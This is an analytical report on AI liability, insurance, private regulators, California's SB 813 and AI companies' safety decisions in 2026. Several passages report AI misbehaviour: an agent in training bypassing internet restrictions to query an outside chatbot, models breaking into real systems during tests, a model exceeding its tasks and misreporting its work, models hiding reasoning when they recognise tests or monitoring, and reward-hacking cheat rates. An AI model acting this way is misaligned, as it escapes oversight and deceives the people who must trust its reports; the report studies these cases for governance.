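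American liability law currently covers harms no company could pay for only weakly. To win a negligence case, an injured person usually has to identify a reasonable precaution the company failed to take. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects courts to treat AI companies similarly, asking whether they ran the usual tests but not whether they should have released the model at all. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so a company could follow every accepted practice and still do great harm.

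Weil would therefore apply strict liability, under which people who use dynamite or keep tigers must pay for any damage they cause, however careful they were. Porcaro (2026) took up the idea in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* after the Hugging Face break-in. The European Union already has strict liability for defective products, though it withdrew a separate directive on AI liability, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*.

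Victims would still have to prove that the AI harmed them, though that may be easier than it sounds. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer that something was wrong without examining the car's software, as the law scholar Anat Lior told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

Strict liability makes it easier for victims to win lawsuits, but a company still can't lose more than it is worth, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

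### Charging for a disaster that didn't happen

Weil proposes making companies pay for large risks when a smaller accident reveals them. Suppose an AI system runs a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives some of them, and they fall ill. Its developers never intended this, and they were lucky that the system revealed its misalignment so early. A more cunning system might have behaved well until it could escape human control.

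The patients would receive compensation for their injuries. Weil would add punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation, to cover the worse disaster the company risked. If releasing the system carried a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the company would owe a millionth of the value of everyone's lives. At $10 million a life, 8 billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion, so the company would owe $80 billion.

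In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each victim's share:

S = N × (Cₚ/Cₜ) × (Eₚ/Eₐ)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to pay for, here $80 billion. Cₚ is the victim's own compensation, and Cₜ is the total compensable harm the company should have expected. Eₚ measures how closely the victim's injury is connected to the larger danger. It is 1 if precautions that halved the chance of the injury would also halve the risk of extinction, and 0.2 if they would cut the risk of extinction by only 10%. Eₐ is the average of Eₚ over all the injuries.

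Suppose the system injures two patients, and each suffers $1 million of harm, the amount the company should have expected. Eₚ is 1 for the first patient, whom the system deceived, and 0.2 for the second, for whom it miscalculated a dose, so the average is 0.6. The first patient would receive about $67 billion in punitive damages and the second about $13 billion. This would give the company a much stronger reason to prevent deception than to prevent arithmetic errors.

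The award also has to reflect the chance that no accident would have happened. If such accidents follow only one release in ten, Cₜ is a tenth as large and the total award rises to $800 billion. A company considering a release would then face a 10% chance of paying $800 billion, an expected loss equal to the $80 billion it ought to take into account. Weil suggests that courts could use the harm that actually occurred for Cₜ. That would be easier, but the award would stay at $80 billion, and the company's expected loss would be only $8 billion.

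### How many warnings would it take?

Weil calls these smaller accidents warning shots, and admits that punitive damages work only if they are much more common than catastrophes. If there are 1,000 warning shots for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the biggest award a court could collect. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies usually stop at about $10 billion, though his proposal assumes that up to $1 trillion might be insurable. The table shows how many warning shots each catastrophe would require:

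| Catastrophe | Loss | If courts can collect $10 billion each time | If courts can collect $1 trillion each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very large cyberattack | $5 trillion | 500 | 5 |
| A million deaths | $10 trillion | 1,000 | 10 |
| Extinction, counting only people now alive | $80,000 trillion | 8 million | 80,000 |

Punitive damages can just cover a one-in-a-million risk of extinction if courts can collect $1 trillion and at least 8% of releases like this one lead to a warning shot. They can't come close to covering a 1% risk, because the company would owe $800 trillion. But the threat of bankruptcy would still be useful. If a warning shot is ten times as likely as extinction, an $800 billion company faces a 10% chance of losing everything to a lawsuit, an expected loss of $80 billion. Without punitive damages, its expected loss from the extinction itself is at most $8 billion.

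Companies might respond by preventing the warning shots instead of the catastrophe. The clinical trial system, like the AI bookkeeper retrained to satisfy auditors, might learn only to hide its deception. Weil accepted this possibility in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and it is why the formula gives so much weight to how closely an injury is connected to the larger danger. Somebody would still have to measure that connection, which would be especially difficult if the system concealed its aims.

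### What a court could do

Judges would have to change the law a great deal to adopt Weil's formula. They allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and have no precedent for basing them on a disaster that didn't happen. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes. But the US Constitution limits punitive damages, and the Supreme Court suggested in 2003 that they should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. The first patient in the example would receive punitive damages of 67,000 times the compensation. A legislature could not override the constitutional limit, so the Court would have to accept that a company should pay for harm it only risked.

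Juries would also have to estimate the risk. If the company's expert put the chance of extinction at one in a billion and the patients' expert put it at one in a thousand, their figures for N would be $80 million and $80 trillion. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed limiting juries' discretion with a checklist of signs that an AI could kill everyone, and raising the damages for each sign present. Weil considers that formula arbitrary, and argues that juries' errors don't matter much as long as they are too high as often as too low. But the errors would not quite cancel out, because a company can't pay more than it has.

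In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a California court over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. The data reported stolen were fairly harmless answers to a hacking test, according to Porcaro, so compensation alone might be small. But the state calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, citing the danger of attacks on infrastructure. It wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

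The complaint says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Warning shots therefore seem common among agents that misbehave before they can do much damage, but we can learn little from that number about a system that waits until it can do more.

Weil also lists dangers that lawsuits can't address, however large the damages. A company that publishes its methods may push rivals into releasing models carelessly, but people harmed by a rival's model could not sue the company that published. Governments are largely immune from lawsuits, so liability would not restrain a military AI project. Companies might also move to countries with weaker laws. Matthew van der Merwe and two co-authors think tort law should mostly serve as a stopgap until regulators can write proper rules. *Tort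 Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) argues against that secondary role, but Weil would consider requiring approval before release, as the FDA does for drugs, if warning shots turned out to be unlikely.

### Insurers as inspectors

An insurer that covers a company's accidents has a financial reason to prevent them. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, Rune Kvist and colleagues (2025) argue that insurance, standards and audits can reinforce one another. Insurers want standards that describe good precautions, and auditors check whether a company meets them. A company that does well in its audit pays a lower premium, and insurers can use claims from those that do badly to see where the standards need to improve. Kvist runs a company that sells AI insurance and certification, so he has a financial interest in this plan.

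Steam boilers provide a precedent. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,000 people. The next year, Connecticut businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, whose engineers examined the boilers it insured. This gave owners expert advice and a financial reason to follow it. But insurers could inspect only the boilers of owners who bought cover. Massachusetts made boiler rules compulsory in 1907, after an explosion at a shoe factory killed 58 people.

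Boilers also failed often enough for insurers to learn what made them dangerous. But frontier AI companies are few, each new model differs from the last, and the worst accidents have not happened yet. An insurer can still make a cautious guess, and Weil thinks this would help if a company's leaders dismissed the danger. But the insurer cares only about losses it has agreed to cover. Suppose a company has $10 billion of cover, and the yearly chance of a $5 trillion cyberattack is 1%. Safeguards that halve that chance would save society an average of $25 billion a year but save the insurer only $50 million, so it could not offer a discount much larger than that.

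The American nuclear industry raises the limit by sharing the cost of large accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each site carries private insurance, most recently $500 million. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability there and leaves Congress to decide how to handle any further costs. Sharing the cost gives each owner a reason to care about the others' safety, and after Three Mile Island the owners set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants. A proposal in Lawfare would similarly make frontier AI companies share liability for damage that the responsible company could not cover. But $16 billion is about 0.3% of $5 trillion, and Weil argues that such a cap makes sense for compensating victims but not for deterring a catastrophe.

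Insurers have been wary of AI. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one source said the figure was much lower. A month later the paper reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI from some business policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to exclude it. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Specialist firms have started selling cover for errors by chatbots and agents, but mostly for losses a business could survive. An executive at the broker Aon said insurers could handle a $400 million loss at one company, but not 10,000 losses at once from the same faulty agent.

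The market is therefore unlikely to provide catastrophe cover unless the law requires companies to buy it. Weil suggests that a regulator could estimate the worst harm a model might do and set the required cover accordingly. A company that couldn't find an insurer to provide it couldn't release the model. Insurers would decide whether to offer the cover, but the regulator would largely determine their decision by choosing the amount. If the regulator required $1 trillion of cover and no insurer could supply that much, the rule would amount to a ban. If it required $10 billion, companies might find cover, but it would not pay for most of the damage in a catastrophe.

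A government could also charge companies a yearly fee for the risk nobody will insure, and spend the money on safety research. Companies would pay the fee before any disaster, rather than afterwards as with damages, so it could apply even to the risk of extinction. The right amount is hard to work out. Weil, who used to campaign for carbon taxes, points out that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, whereas two AI models of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A fee based on size would give companies no reason to make a model of a given size safer.

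### Regulators that compete for customers

Private organisations could also take over some of the regulator's work. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments set the level of safety they want and license private regulators to achieve it. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators could be businesses or charities and would compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the government's target. Clark and Hadfield's later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), explains that governments could authorise the regulators to collect fines and impose requirements on their clients.

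Such competition could easily lower standards, because companies would prefer a lenient regulator. Clark and Hadfield answer that private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protected the public, since the government would set that target and could withdraw their licences. This could work for self-driving cars, because officials would soon notice if one regulator's clients had twice as many crashes per million miles as another's.

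If a private regulator did too little to prevent catastrophes, officials probably couldn't tell from its record in time. Suppose one regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another's have a 0.1% chance. The first regulator's clients are ten times as dangerous, but it still has a 95% chance of going five years without a catastrophe, compared with 99.5% for the second. If the first were also cheaper, it would win customers. To tell the two apart, officials would have to test models themselves or check the regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise they hoped to leave to the private sector.

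The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from a two-year study of pollution audits in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. The auditors' reports became much more accurate, and the factories reduced their pollution. The method relied on inspectors being able to repeat a measurement and get a clear answer, which is harder when testing whether an AI would try to escape.

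AI auditors face another conflict of interest, because the people who understand frontier models best often come from the companies that make them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests making auditors' staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off auditors' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff who have worked in the industry. Stricter limits would make auditors more independent but leave them with fewer experts.

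### California's experiment

California has tried to create a market in AI auditing through a bill, SB 813. The original version, introduced in 2025, offered developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a model if a private body approved by the attorney general had certified that model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A later draft replaced immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove.

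Under both versions, a company with a certificate would have had less to fear from lawsuits, so its insurer would have had less reason to inspect it. Legislators eventually removed the presumption, as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much milder law on 9 September 2026. It requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" that assess the risks of AI systems, but companies don't have to hire one. The audited company may pay the auditor, though the payment can't depend on the result. If someone sues the company, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), so an audit gives the company some legal benefit but not immunity.

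A companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors who check compliance with state AI laws to register by 2029 and forbids them from evaluating their own earlier work. Newsom has also moved the deadline for SB 813's criteria up to May 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The system has not started, so nobody knows how many companies will choose an audit or how strict the auditors will be.

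Newsom asked four experts, including Hadfield, to recommend something stronger. In November they proposed mandatory independent testing, with the state setting the standards and licensing the auditors. They also suggested that officials consider choosing the auditor for each evaluation, one of the changes tested in Gujarat. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that a METR staff member had told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to keep AI companies happy so they can continue working with them. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported that the panel would also let the state order a dangerous model to shut down in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement. These recommendations need new legislation.

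### How private are these tools?

Hadfield's involvement in both proposals shows how little separates a regulatory market from ordinary regulation. Each of the market-led tools needs the state to do something that markets can't:

| Tool | What the state provides | Harms it handles best | When it could help prevent extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Courts and rules on damages | Traceable accidents that a company can pay for | If smaller accidents usually come first |
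| Insurance | A duty to buy cover, and a plan for losses above the limit | Accidents insurers can price | If precautions against smaller losses also prevent it |
| Private regulators | Licences, targets and checks on the auditors | Dangers that tests can detect | If tests reveal the danger and somebody can block the release |

Tabarrok's objections to government therefore apply here too, though less to courts than to compulsory insurance. A judge needs less foresight than a licensing agency, because much of the evidence appears after an accident. But an official who sets the amount of compulsory insurance has nearly as much power as one who issues licences, and could be just as vulnerable to lobbying.

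These tools are most useful if dangerous AI systems cause smaller accidents first. If a system behaves well until it can take over, lawsuits and insurance claims can't be relied on to reveal the danger. Auditors would have to detect it before release, and someone would need the authority to stop the company, which is close to the approval system that Weil would keep in reserve.

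## What have AI companies done when safety was costly?

In most cases, only the company that built a model can decide to hold it back. Commercial incentives give it some reason to be careful, and people who trust the private sector often expect more care than those incentives require. The best test of that trust is how companies have acted when caution meant losing money or time, since any company will be careful when it loses nothing by it.

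### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on whether they had kept these commitments.

They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who find flaws in its systems. Two researchers separately applied every test to every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 results and settled the rest with their colleagues. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Meta and Amazon scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple 13%.

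A company could lose points for not disclosing something it had done, so a low score doesn't prove that it broke a promise. A company with a high score might have taken the same measures without promising to. Some commitments were also so vague that the researchers gave a point for any constructive step.

The results for individual commitments are more useful, because some commitments are more burdensome than others. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. They did much worse at showing that they protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's supervision. The average score on this commitment was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores.) Some of the 11 hardly develop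 models, and a detailed description of security measures could help thieves. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to pass two of the three tests, so companies can provide some evidence of their security without publishing every detail.

A safety team can delay a product only if it has real authority. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their safety teams such authority, for example by making safety checks part of every launch. OpenAI had the best overall score but did not show this.

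At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made promises that bear more directly on costly decisions. Each promised to publish a safety framework stating which risks it considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Wang and colleagues did not score these promises. Counting the frameworks would not show whether companies follow them when doing so is expensive, but the changes Anthropic and OpenAI have made to theirs provide some evidence.

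### Rules that companies can rewrite

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorts models into safety levels and requires stronger safeguards before Anthropic releases a model at a higher level. The company promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3, so that the next rules would be written before it needed them.

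In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections, because the model might help a novice make a biological weapon. By then the company had dropped part of its 2023 promise, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated, that it had revised the system in October 2024, and that its current policy described the abilities that would put a model at level 4. But the original promise had also covered tests to give early warning of those abilities, and the new policy left them out.

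Other changes made the policy stricter. According to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, Anthropic promised in another 2025 revision to add security measures for any model that could help a state with moderate resources develop chemical or biological weapons, or that could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. A company has good reason to revise its rules as it learns more about its models. But Anthropic removed the requirement for early-warning tests before that requirement could delay a product, so nobody found out whether the company would have obeyed it.

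OpenAI added a rule about competitors to its framework in 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, presented the rule as a quotation, "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well," but OpenAI's announcement doesn't use those words.

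The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Once a rival has released a model that can help people make biological weapons, a second such model may add little danger, so OpenAI could truthfully say the overall risk had hardly changed. If every company adopted this rule, the least careful one would lower the standard for the rest. OpenAI could answer that its safeguards protect few people if a terrorist can use a rival's model instead. That is a good argument for rules that bind every company, but it also means OpenAI's caution depends partly on its competitors.

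### What companies gave up in 2026

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training was searching for information about the author of a blog post. It was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found that the system for looking up internet addresses still connected to the real internet, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. It tested the route with a question about the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions, most containing clues from its task. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

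OpenAI abandoned that model and paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI has since built a control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

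*ChatGPT Turns 4* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI later said the pause had hurt its competitive position. The pause is one of the better examples of restraint, because the agent's questions were harmless and OpenAI stopped far more than the run that had gone wrong. But it came only two months after the Hugging Face break-in, when another escape would have been especially embarrassing.

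About a week after the pause began, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held the model back and said its new safety requirements were slowing releases.

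A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*, so the delay lasted weeks. Customers would also have noticed the faults Jain described, and few people want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. The case therefore supports Zuckerberg's argument that customers reward alignment. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would give up profits to prevent a harm its customers couldn't see.

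Anthropic's main example is harder to explain as a response to customer pressure. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.) Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and he would extend it if necessary.

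He considers six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland estimates that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only days. The weights are also Anthropic's most valuable property, and the company had promised the White House in 2023 that it would protect them.

Anthropic may have given up more in an earlier delay. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was. Claude came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, so without the delay Anthropic might have launched the first successful chatbot. The decision is good evidence of the founders' attitude at the time, though the company was then much smaller and had far fewer investors to satisfy.

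The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. Anyone can download the model and train it on the missing material.

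### A doubtful release and two resignations

OpenAI has also released a model without knowing whether it was safe, according to Rodriguez. Testers found that, about half the time, an Astra model could tell it was being tested. When they told it that someone was reading the log of its reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. OpenAI released it and called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model".

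The testers did not say that the model was dangerous, and tests it did not recognise as tests could still provide some reassurance. If a model behaved well in 100 such tests, it would probably misbehave in fewer than about 3% of similar situations. But researchers have to know which tests the model recognised, and that is harder if it writes down less of its reasoning. Such a result also would not rule out that the model was waiting for a chance to take control.

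OpenAI's November statement helps explain why the company might release such a model. OpenAI accepts that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it also restricts what models can do and monitors them, in the hope that one safeguard will work if another fails. But it says monitors work better when a model writes down its intentions. If the model recognises tests and hides its reasoning, both testing and monitoring become less reliable.

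Two researchers who left Anthropic in late summer 2026 thought competition made such decisions more likely. Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, saying that neither company was acting responsibly, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). He left two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares, so he probably did not resign for money, though he still owned OpenAI shares.

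However, Coxon said he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals. He feared that pressure to move fast would make teams skip steps, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He also thought people in the industry were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and used this to justify pressing on. He rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. His resignation therefore shows what an insider expected to happen, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic broke a safety rule.

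Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's confidence that people can build AI safely. In the same week, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which its models had broken into real systems during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet.

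Joe Benton had recently left Anthropic's safety team and was about to join the evaluator METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argued that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety because falling behind is too damaging. Benton thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck.

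These departures are evidence against the idea that staff who know the companies well trust them to be cautious. They don't show that Anthropic is less careful than its rivals, because a company that attracts researchers worried about safety will probably have more of them leave over those worries than a company that never hired any.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has begun to carry out Amodei's September promise to embed outside evaluators. By October, six staff from METR, an outside evaluator, had company laptops, office space at Anthropic and access to internal systems similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how the models are built, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require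 narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material.

METR has unusually strong rights. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and METR was the only evaluator at the highest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, was at the lowest level and needed the company's permission to publish. Even METR's rights followed difficult negotiations. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

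OpenAI had promised similar access but had not presented a plan by 19 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic and Accenture each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will also evaluate Claude. METR takes no money from AI companies, which avoids one conflict of interest, but Anthropic still chose its own evaluator. In the Gujarat study of pollution audits, auditors became more accurate when factories could no longer choose or pay them.

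Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, praised the promise but thinks neither company has fully kept it, because even a company with nothing embarrassing to hide has intellectual property to protect. The information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks may also help a competitor. METR's freedom to complain about redactions would at least let it tell the public when a company withheld such information, but would not let it stop a release.

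### Can companies compete to be safer?

Anthropic agreed to admit evaluators before its rivals did. Its leaders hope such examples will start what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes its safety methods so others can copy them. When a researcher chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

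AI companies have imitated each other to some extent. Other leading companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators soon after Amodei proposed it. It is less clear that companies copy each other's behaviour as readily as their announcements.

If competition were already making all companies safer, one might expect their models to behave about equally well. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan published tests of how often AI agents cheat, meaning that they exploit a loophole to get a good score without really doing the task. The figures below come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and, for an October test by the Center for AI Safety called CheatBench, IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*:

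| Developer | Gray Swan, December | CheatBench, October |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | — |
| Anthropic | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Meta | — | 39% (Muse Spark 1.3) |
| xAI | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 78% (Grok) |
| Google | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 75% (Gemini) |

The tests use different tasks, so the two columns aren't comparable, but both showed very large differences between models on sale at the same time. Evidently a company can stay in business while selling a model that cheats in half of its test runs. Models from the same company can differ just as much. Gray Swan found that another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in only 8.0% of runs.

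No company is best at everything. Two of Google's models were the hardest to manipulate with malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document. These attacks succeeded in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases against those models, and in 94.3% against Nvidia's weakest model.

The results are partly encouraging for people who trust competition. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable models, took the top seven places in Gray Swan's cheating test, so good behaviour doesn't seem to prevent a company from leading the market. Buyers have had little independent information until now, and Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes the tracker will start a race to the top. But such a race would mostly improve behaviour that tests can measure, and a model that recognises a test can cheat less during it than in ordinary use.

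Amodei also acknowledges that the race to the top works best if Anthropic leads the industry, because other companies are then more likely to follow its example, but that leading also speeds up its rivals. Mowshowitz considers this a bad tradeoff. He thinks Anthropic encourages other companies to race towards both superintelligence and Anthropic's own standard of safety, which he calls "still woefully inadequate". He also doubts that Anthropic needs to lead, since Amodei says a company can set an example from second place.

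Whether the bargain is bad depends on how much Anthropic's example lowers the risk of catastrophe and how much sooner its presence brings superintelligence, and nobody has measured either. Suppose the example lowers the risk from 10% to 8%, but superintelligence arrives sooner and leaves less time for safety research that would cut the remaining risk by a tenth each year. Losing two years of research would raise the risk to 9.9%, and losing three would raise it above the 10% it would have been without Anthropic. If the example lowered the risk only to 9.5%, as someone with Mowshowitz's view might expect, losing six months would cancel the benefit.

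### Would they stop if more were at stake?

The sacrifices companies made in 2026 lasted days or weeks. A company that learned its methods could not control superintelligence might have to stop for years while a rival continued. Small sacrifices are weak evidence of what it would do then, because a company that cares only about profit will often make them too.

A short delay is only weak evidence that a company is principled. An observer might start out thinking a company is equally likely to be principled, and so willing to stop whatever the cost, or merely prudent, and so willing to stop only when it costs little. If they expect 95% of principled companies and 80% of prudent ones to accept a six-week delay, seeing that delay should raise their estimate that the company is principled only from 50% to 54%. If the company instead stopped for a year while its rivals went on, and the observer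 had expected this from 90% of principled companies but 5% of prudent ones, the estimate should rise from 50% to 95%. These percentages are invented, but they show why people would learn more from one very costly decision than from several that cost little.

A pause of the same length will probably also set a company back further as AI speeds up research. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI says its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers do. If AI made a rival's research five times faster, an 11-day pause would set OpenAI back as much as a 55-day pause would today. Companies would then have the most reason to skimp on safety when they were close together and close to the prize, as the race model predicts.

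But the reasons to stop might also grow stronger. Executives and staff may be more careful about a danger they have seen themselves, and a serious accident could persuade rivals to stop together. In its essay on 30 November, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. Amodei has also said that Anthropic would stop if necessary, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei expects to recognise that moment and then act on it.

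Both companies also want more than voluntary restraint. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". OpenAI wants shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. It proposes a series of capability thresholds that a company could pass only after showing it had sufficient safeguards. The first would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. If OpenAI failed the test at a threshold it had published in advance, and stopped while others continued, that would be far better evidence than an 11-day pause.
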